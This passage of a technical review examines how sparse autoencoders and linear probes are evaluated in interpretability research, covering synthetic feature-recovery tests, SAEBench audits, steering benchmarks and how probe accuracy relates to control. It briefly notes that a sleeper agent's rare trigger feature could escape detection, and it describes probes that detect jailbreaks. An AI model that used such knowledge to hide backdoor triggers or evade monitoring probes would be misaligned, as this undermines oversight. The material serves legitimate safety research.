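Gao and colleagues themselves point out an extreme case where this reasoning fails. A hypothetical SAE has infinitely many latents, pointing in every possible direction, and only one may be active at a time. Some latent always points exactly along the activation, so L0 is 1 and the reconstruction is perfect. No real SAE could beat this on the usual plot. But this SAE only gives each activation its own label and doesn't show what different activations have in common.

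The L1 penalty pushes ordinary SAEs in the same direction. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features, "dog" and "labrador", each with strength 1. Two separate latents reproduce it with a penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them reproduces it equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses this kind of reduction to show that, with enough latents, one latent per data point is an optimal solution.

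Dorrell also proved that with a limited number of latents, an optimal SAE of this type never has one latent that is active only when another is. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent can't coexist with a latent for all dogs. Either the "dog" latent stays inactive on labradors (*feature absorption*), or separate latents for each kind of dog replace it (*feature splitting*). Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, using the SAE's training data, and found no violations of the condition behind this result. The absence of a general "dog" latent may therefore be due to the loss function and provide no evidence about the language model.

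### When the correct features reconstruct worse

Reconstruction can favour the wrong features even in small sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features were active at once, and some tended to occur together. An SAE trained with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 11 learned the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent became a mixture of features.

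They then built an SAE by hand from the correct features and limited it to 5 active latents as well. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The trained SAE reconstructed better whenever L0 was below 11, so anyone choosing by the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would have rejected the SAE with the correct features.

An example with two features, adapted from their proof, shows why. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular and have strength 1 when active. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. The second latent points along $f_2$, and the first can tilt from $f_1$ towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$.

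| Input | Share of inputs | Error with no tilt | Error with a tilt of 34° |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ together | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.400 | 0.154 |

The average error is $0.4\sin^2\theta+0.4(1-\sin2\theta)$. A small tilt reduces the error on inputs with both features by an amount proportional to $\theta$ but increases the error on inputs with $f_1$ alone by an amount proportional only to $\theta^2$, so some tilt always lowers the average. If the second latent can move too, the error can fall to zero with one latent along $f_1$ and the other along $f_1+f_2$, even though neither latent then represents $f_2$ by itself.

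Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that this mixing happens with any number of features. If some inputs contain more active features than the SAE may use, a small change away from the correct solution lowers the error. In an experiment with five features, they started an SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8, below the data's average of 2 active features. Training still mixed the features.

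The proof implies that any two features that sometimes occur together will mix, but in the experiments uncorrelated features stayed separate and negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. The difference is probably because the proof assumes an SAE without biases, while trained SAEs have biases that can absorb each feature's average contribution.

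The plot misleads in this way only when L0 is too low, but nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the latents' directions are, since mixing gives different latents shared components. In their artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it pointed to an L0 of about 200 to 250, while most public SAEs use less than 100. If that estimate is right, many published comparisons fall in the range where the plot is misleading. The estimate is rough, because in some layers the similarity hardly changes over a wide range of L0.

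### Thousands of known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of choosing L0 by setting it to the true average number of active features. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest latent, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

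In one version of the data, some features were much more common than others. All four designs reached 71 per cent explained variance.

| Design | Features recovered, varying frequency | Features recovered, constant frequency |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 43% | 99.9% |
| BatchTopK | 7–9% | 3 of 3,200 |
| JumpReLU | 7–9% | Almost none |
| Matryoshka | 7–9% | Almost none |

Explained variance therefore did not show that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were common. Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 316,000, and explained variance gives rare features very little weight. The rarer half, 1,600 features, makes up less than 1 per cent of all feature occurrences, so an SAE could miss all of them and lose only about one percentage point of explained variance. A feature that is active only when a sleeper agent's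 trigger is present could easily be that rare.

In the other version, every feature was equally common, so frequency can't explain the poor recovery. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders still explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 can come fairly close to most activations even if no latent matches a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to choose useful combinations of directions that stay close to random. They also tested this idea by freezing the directions at random values.

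They attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK showed no such advantage on real activations, and they conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified data.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more elaborate data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and some could be active only when a more general feature was. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to explain whatever the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery but poor reconstruction. Packing the features into fewer dimensions raised Matching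 Pursuit's explained variance and lowered its recovery.

### How far synthetic data resembles real activations

Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs show a similar contrast on real language models, where researchers judge them by benchmark tasks. This suggests that SynthSAEBench's data resemble real activations in some relevant ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, another 2026 paper, uses the same data to check whether other SAE scores reflect how well an SAE recovers the true features.

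The best design varies between synthetic tests. Matryoshka recovered features best in SynthSAEBench but did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Chaudhry and colleagues found that TopK worked reasonably well when the feature directions were unrelated, but that over 95 per cent of its latents died when the directions shared a strong component. They trained TopK without the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to keep latents alive, so ordinary training might do better.

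Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features occur independently, unlike those in real networks, but argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. That isn't clear, because their features are unusually crowded. Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, and 20 features are active in 100 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768. SynthSAEBench adds correlations and hierarchy, yet the latents of its best SAEs detected their matching features fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines precision with the share of occurrences detected. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since this average covers only the 4,096 latents and most of the 16,384 features have no latent of their own.

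Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, or how much they overlap and correlate, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose these values for their synthetic tests. Some concepts may not correspond to single directions at all. The tests still show that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, since one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee, but they can't show what share of a real model's features an SAE has found.

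### What reconstruction does establish

Poor reconstruction is informative because, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out, an SAE that can't reconstruct the activations can't fully explain them.

Reconstruction error can also predict how much worse a language model performs when an SAE's output replaces its activations. Gao and colleagues found a close relationship between the two among SAEs of the same design and L0 but different sizes. The loss in performance can look small or large depending on the comparison. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model kept 98.2 per cent of the performance it would have lost if those activations had been set to zero. But the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

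*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that good reconstruction implies recovery of the true features when almost every input contains at most one active feature. Mixing features has no benefit in this case because they rarely occur together. Language model activations probably contain many features at once, so this case is far from realistic.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a more general result. It requires an SAE with the right number of active latents and an error within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible for its size. No two features may always occur together, and their strengths must vary enough. An SAE with $m$ latents then recovers every feature $i$ for which

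$$p_i \;\ge\; C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active, the sum covers all features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. A feature is thus sure to be recovered if it is common enough compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary combined.

This doesn't contradict the results of Korznikov and colleagues. Their SAEs had a latent for every feature, so the correct dictionary could have left almost no error if the encoder had chosen the right latents. Three of the designs left about a third of the variance unexplained, which is far from the best possible result. For a real language model, the best possible result is unknown, so we can't tell whether 71 per cent is close to it.

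Peng and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs find the same common features as smaller ones, as their theory implies. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method.

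*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if repeated training runs keep producing SAEs with different features, those SAEs can't all have found the true ones. But agreement between SAEs doesn't prove that the features they share are true. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. By that standard, an equal mixture of two perpendicular features would match both, since its similarity with each is 0.71. SAEs trained on similar data could also learn the same mixtures. In one SAE with 4,096 latents, a single latent responded both to mathematical transforms and to the Transformers robots, while the largest SAE represented the two separately.

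The largest SAEs also had latents for both general and specific concepts, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. Dorrell's analysis rules this out for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but Peng and colleagues used TopK, where merging a general concept with a specific one doesn't reduce any penalty. In one of their examples, the latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest.

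## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks and practical use

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found a model's true features, so researchers also test what the latents can do. A latent for French text, for example, should be active on French and little else, and switching it off should mainly affect how the model handles French. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined eight measures, most of them tests of this kind, and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It has since become the standard set of tests for new designs.

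### Five task-like scores

*Sparse probing* measures how well a single SAE latent matches a labelled concept, such as whether a product review is positive. The test selects the latent whose average value differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. High accuracy indicates a good match. Versions with two or five latents allow for concepts that the SAE has split across several latents.

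In *automated interpretation*, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

The other three tests edit the latents. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) uses a deliberately biased classifier. If every doctor in its training data is a man and every nurse a woman, a classifier for profession will partly learn to detect gender. SCR zeroes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a separate classifier for each of several categories, then zeroes the latents that matter most to one of them. An SAE scores highly if that classifier gets worse while the others are unaffected.

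RAVEL tests whether edits to latents can change one fact and leave related facts alone. For example, it might copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still completes a sentence about the language of Parisians with "French". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The SAEs with the best reconstruction were not the best at these tasks. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction when fewer than 100 latents were active at once, but over most of the usual range of L0 they came first on five of the eight measures, including sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretation for every design, but it lowered SCR scores for most designs other than Matryoshka.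 Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, so the best design may depend on the model.

The task-like scores therefore contain information that reconstruction scores don't, but it is less clear whether this information reflects how useful an SAE is. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, and that they kept those tasks to cover a wide range of abilities.

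### Random networks and frozen parts

If a score reflects concepts that a language model has learned, it should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and scored the latents using automated interpretation. For the larger models, the scores were close to those of SAEs for the trained versions, and explained variance was often similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

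A random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, and its later layers preserve much of that information. An SAE can therefore have a latent that responds to just one word, and such a latent is very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, interpretation scores fell to about chance.

They also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The SAEs for trained models had therefore found something different, but the interpretation score didn't reflect it.

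Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. In their best-known comparison, SAEs with constrained random parts scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

This is less damning than it sounds, because the closest matches came from a "soft-frozen" version that could still learn a good deal. Each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a 37-degree rotation can give a latent a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. The encoder was also free to learn. It alone determines when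 a latent is active, and automated interpretation and sparse probing depend only on that.

Fully freezing the encoder or the decoder lowered most of the scores. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, and the RAVEL score was 0.63. With a frozen decoder, RAVEL scores were between 0.57 and 0.62.

Sparse probing scores dropped much less. At one setting, an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained SAE, and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Karvonen and colleagues also got 0.65 on the same layer by probing the raw activation values without an SAE. A good SAE therefore beats no SAE by only a few points on this test, which makes it hard to tell a good SAE from a mediocre one.

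In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found two scores that distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones in models that process images. None of the existing scores they tried did so reliably. The first new score measures how well groups of latents match attributes that people have labelled. The second uses pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped, and measures whether the matching latents switch on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the changed images, so the two scores can rank SAEs differently. Both scores need a list of labelled concepts, so neither can assess latents for concepts that nobody has labelled.

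### An audit of the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, examined six of its scores, including one from a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, which shows how much of a score is noise.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
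|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The smallest reliable difference in TPP is nearly as large as the TPP score itself. For ordinary sparse probing it is 0.035, so noise in a single pair of runs could produce a gap about as large as the 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found between constrained and fully trained SAEs.

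Chanin then tracked the scores of four quite different SAEs during training. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. For two of the four, SCR fell even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

A sound test's score could still fall during training, because training improves reconstruction and could in principle make the latents worse. To check whether the tests were at fault, Chanin used synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. On SCR, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an SAE built from the true features. With 500 latents removed, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs had recovered the features. For TPP at its standard setting, the correlation was −0.03. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics.

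Sparse probing did better, correlating with recovery at 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs had room to represent at least partly. But it hardly distinguished good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check automated interpretation or RAVEL in this way, because they need real text and a real language model.

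The hardest test used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each trained three times. This is close to the comparison a researcher makes when adjusting a design. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the four versions that were clearly larger than chance variation. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of the 113-dataset probing test. On several other measures, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. The measures' rankings also barely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the very different SAEs.

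Most of the measures precise enough to guide small improvements to SAEs are the reconstruction measures that SAEBench was meant to supplement, and those measures can be precise without being valid.

The audit weakens SAEBench's evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they scored best. Some evidence still favors them, since they also scored best on sparse probing and RAVEL, and they recovered features best in SynthSAEBench.

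Averaging over latents can also mislead, according to a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind. They describe an SAE in which most latents respond to specific pairs of words, while a small group of incomprehensible latents does all the reconstruction. Its average interpretation score would still be excellent. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

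### Detecting concepts

Even a reliable benchmark for comparing SAEs doesn't show whether any of them is better than a simpler tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected the 113 datasets that Chanin's preferred test relies on and used them to compare SAEs with ordinary classifiers. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

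Kantamneni and colleagues trained some probes on the model's activations, which is the usual method, and others on a small set of SAE latents. They expected the latents to help most when data were scarce or messy, because a classifier that uses meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved results. To make the comparison fair, they imitated a developer who picks the method that does best on validation data for each task, then applies it to new test data. With plenty of balanced data, the developer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other, and they didn't beat an ordinary probe when up to half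 of the training labels were wrong.

They also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but it didn't respond to the French translation at all, and its AUC on translated text was 0.64. Automated interpretation had described it as responding to mentions of living rooms, which was true only in English.

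Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined information from every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat an ordinary last-token probe on 19.6 per cent of datasets, compared with 2.2 per cent for SAE probes that used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. The researchers write in a post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

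They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, which mostly aimed at better reconstruction. Newer designs did slightly better on this task, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Smith and colleagues tested a use closer to AI safety, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on requests that included some known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and tested the probes on jailbreaks they had not seen. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999. Probes on about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

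The SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks. A developer who checked the reconstruction only on familiar data would have missed the larger drop on the new jailbreaks.

Their own experiment and the wider pattern of results led the team to put less effort into improving SAEs and more into other approaches, while keeping SAEs as one tool among several. They also became less sure that the experiment was a fair test, since harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts that even an ideal SAE would spread over many latents. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that probes on a model's true features might be only slightly better than ordinary ones. Poor probing results are therefore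 good evidence against using SAEs for probing, but weaker evidence that their latents are wrong.

### Steering

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering models. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE latents with descriptions written by a language model. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, and gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples of each concept.

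For steering, the model had to work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language-model judge gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. One steered model, asked how to say "good evening" in French, answered correctly and then warned against drinking too much. The concept was alcohol, and the answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall.

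| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
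| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

SAEs were far behind the best methods at both detection and steering. Choosing the latent with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, so detection scores would have been a poor guide to steering performance. The linear probe shows this mismatch even more clearly. The detection task may also be too easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

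Some of the apparent failures are due to inaccurate descriptions. If a latent's Neuronpedia description is wrong, the latent will seem to fail even if it controls some other concept perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss broader ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can steer much better than this. They replaced the automatic descriptions with human-assigned tags from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They ran the posts through a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag and inactive on others. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

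For several forums, the average steering score was close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6 for this model. Wu and colleagues had found SAE scores between 0.14 and 0.19 on the same model. Prompting still did better than the new SAE method.

Jørgensen and Hansen present setting the steering strength separately for each latent as one of the changes. They write that Wu and colleagues used a single value for all latents. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this change probably explains little of the difference.

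As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and got results much like those in AxBench. The improvement therefore came mainly from the choice of latents and labels. Better labels can't fully explain it, because latents picked by the new method also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test LoRA on their new concepts, and instead took its score from AxBench's more awkward list. The new concepts included everyday topics such as China and dinosaurs. Prompting also scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Prompting was the only rival method tested on the new concepts, and it outperformed the SAEs. The paper's full title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but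 showing this would require testing the other baselines on the same concepts, which the paper doesn't do.

The method also failed to steer a Llama model well. The judge made mistakes too. For example, it gave no credit for the concept "Spain" when the steered model had switched to Spanish.

The two papers largely answer different questions. Wu and colleagues measured how well a typical latent does what its automatic description implies, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the best-matched latents do. AxBench is the more relevant test for a developer who needs to control a particular concept, because they can't swap it for whichever concept the SAE represents best.

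The reply contains a case where a simple score predicted control. When Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering latents by their influence on the output and relied on how closely each latent matched its tag, steering was only modestly worse. In AxBench, better detection had not improved steering. The results likely differ because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches between many latents and many tags, while Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list.

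### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probing and steering start with a known concept, which gives supervised methods an advantage because they can learn from labelled examples. SAEs don't need a list of concepts in advance, so they may be more useful for exploration.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have already helped researchers find faults in datasets. While preparing their test of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The researchers corrected the data before training any of the probes they compared, so an SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent results.

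Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI writing, where AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They later found the same fault without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. The SAE was more convenient because its latents came with descriptions and separated several patterns at once.

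In another dataset, one latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled as grammatical. A vote among three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe did. The two were about equally accurate on the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. A probe trained on wrong labels learns to repeat them, but the SAE learned its latents without labels.

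Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on two image models' representations of about 910,000 CT and MRI images. Many latents corresponded to a recognisable body region, type of scan or viewing angle, although nobody had given the SAEs those concepts. A separate model described 100 latents for each image model. Given five candidate descriptions, a judge picked the right one for 83 latents from one image model and 70 from the other.

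Ten latents recovered 87.8 per cent of the AUC that one model's full representation achieved in classifying anatomy. This percentage overstates how much they retained, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which would count as recovering 55 per cent. The full representation scored 0.907 and the ten latents about 0.80, so the latents kept roughly 73 per cent of the improvement over guessing. Wesp and colleagues didn't compare them with other ways of summarising an image in ten numbers, so the result doesn't show that an SAE is the best choice.

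The study did include a control network with random weights. SAEs trained on this network explained between 59 and 92 per cent of the variance, and the upper end of that range overlaps with the results for the trained network. On the anatomy tasks, however, their AUC was only between 0.61 and 0.65. An untrained network probably contains less anatomical information, so the low AUC may not reflect a flaw in the SAEs. Even so, the AUC revealed a difference between the two networks that the reconstruction score could easily have hidden.

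The latents also allowed users to search the images with text. A language model matched a request for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient to suitable latents, and the system retrieved images in which those latents were active. The search found the right kind of scan with one image model, but with the other, which had the better reconstruction score, it returned chest images because no latent represented abdominal CT scans specifically.

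## Probe accuracy and control of behaviour

Probes are easier to check than SAE latents because a probe starts from a property that people have already labelled. But a probe that detects a property accurately may not be useful for controlling it. In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts and the worst at steering. This result gives little support to developers who hope to make a model more honest by using a probe to find a direction that represents dishonesty and subtracting it from the model's activations.

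The hope that an accurate probe can be used to control a model's behaviour combines three claims about the probed property. The property is *readable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The model *uses* it, meaning that later layers rely on that information to produce the output. It is also *controllable*, meaning that editing the activations changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. Probe accuracy is direct evidence only that the property is readable.

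A probe can read information from a model's activations even when that information doesn't affect the model's next word, and activations contain much information of this kind. Successful steering also doesn't necessarily show that the model normally uses the property, because a large enough change to the activations in an unusual direction may disturb later layers in a consistent way.

### Control tasks, erasure and editing

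Researchers worried early on that high accuracy might reflect the probe more than the model. With enough training data, a flexible probe can learn a task almost by itself, using the activations only to identify the current word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their *control task* assigns each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that, at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than probes with several layers.

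*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal control model just memorises a list of words and their labels.

Some recent controls target a particular shortcut instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

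Selectivity still tests only whether a property can be read from a model's activations. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* to test whether the model uses the property. They erased the property from the activations, let the model continue and checked whether its predictions changed. As Shafran and Geva (2026) note in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, this work showed that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance to the model's behaviour. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues similarly found that the place where a method locates a stored fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it.

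A model can also fail to express something that a probe can read. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models whether one thing causes another, then asked again with cause and effect swapped. It reports that the activations can encode the direction of causation even when the models' yes-or-no answers don't express it.

### Why the most accurate direction can be a weak lever

A simple model of activations shows how accuracy and control can conflict. Suppose the activations with and without a property have normal distributions with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the noise, meaning all the variation unrelated to the property. The most accurate linear probe then has the weights

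$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

This is the difference between the class means, multiplied by the inverse of the noise covariance. Logistic regression, a common way to train probes, approaches the same direction as the amount of data grows. If the two classes are equally common, a probe along any direction $v$ has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|v^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)|}{2\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}\right)$$

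where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A direction can therefore score well either because the property moves the activations a long way along it or because there is very little noise along it.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The probed property raises the first by 1 on average and has no effect on the second, so the mean difference is $(1,0)$. The noise in each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two noise terms is 0.9. The second coordinate contains no information about the property by itself, but it can be used to predict most of the noise in the first. The best probe therefore subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, which reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.19.

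Now suppose the later layers respond to the sum of the two coordinates. The table compares the effect of adding a step of length 1 in each of three directions.

| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (0.74, −0.67) | 87% | 0.07 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 69% | 1.00 |
| Equal parts of both, (0.71, 0.71) | 60% | 1.41 |

The most accurate direction hardly affects the sum, because its two parts nearly cancel. A developer could push about 13 times harder to match the effect of the mean difference, but this would raise the first coordinate by 10 and lower the second by 9. Those coordinates normally rise and fall together, so the later layers would receive an activation unlike those they normally process. This may be one reason strong steering often produces broken text.

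The result depends on what the later layers compute. If they also subtracted 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, the most accurate probe's direction would be the best one for controlling behaviour too. Probe accuracy depends only on the means and the noise, so accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

### What the later layers respond to

Shafran and Geva work out what such a term would look like in a real language model. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to a set of related next tokens. For refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't". Adding a small vector $v$ to an activation changes this probability by approximately

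$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)$$

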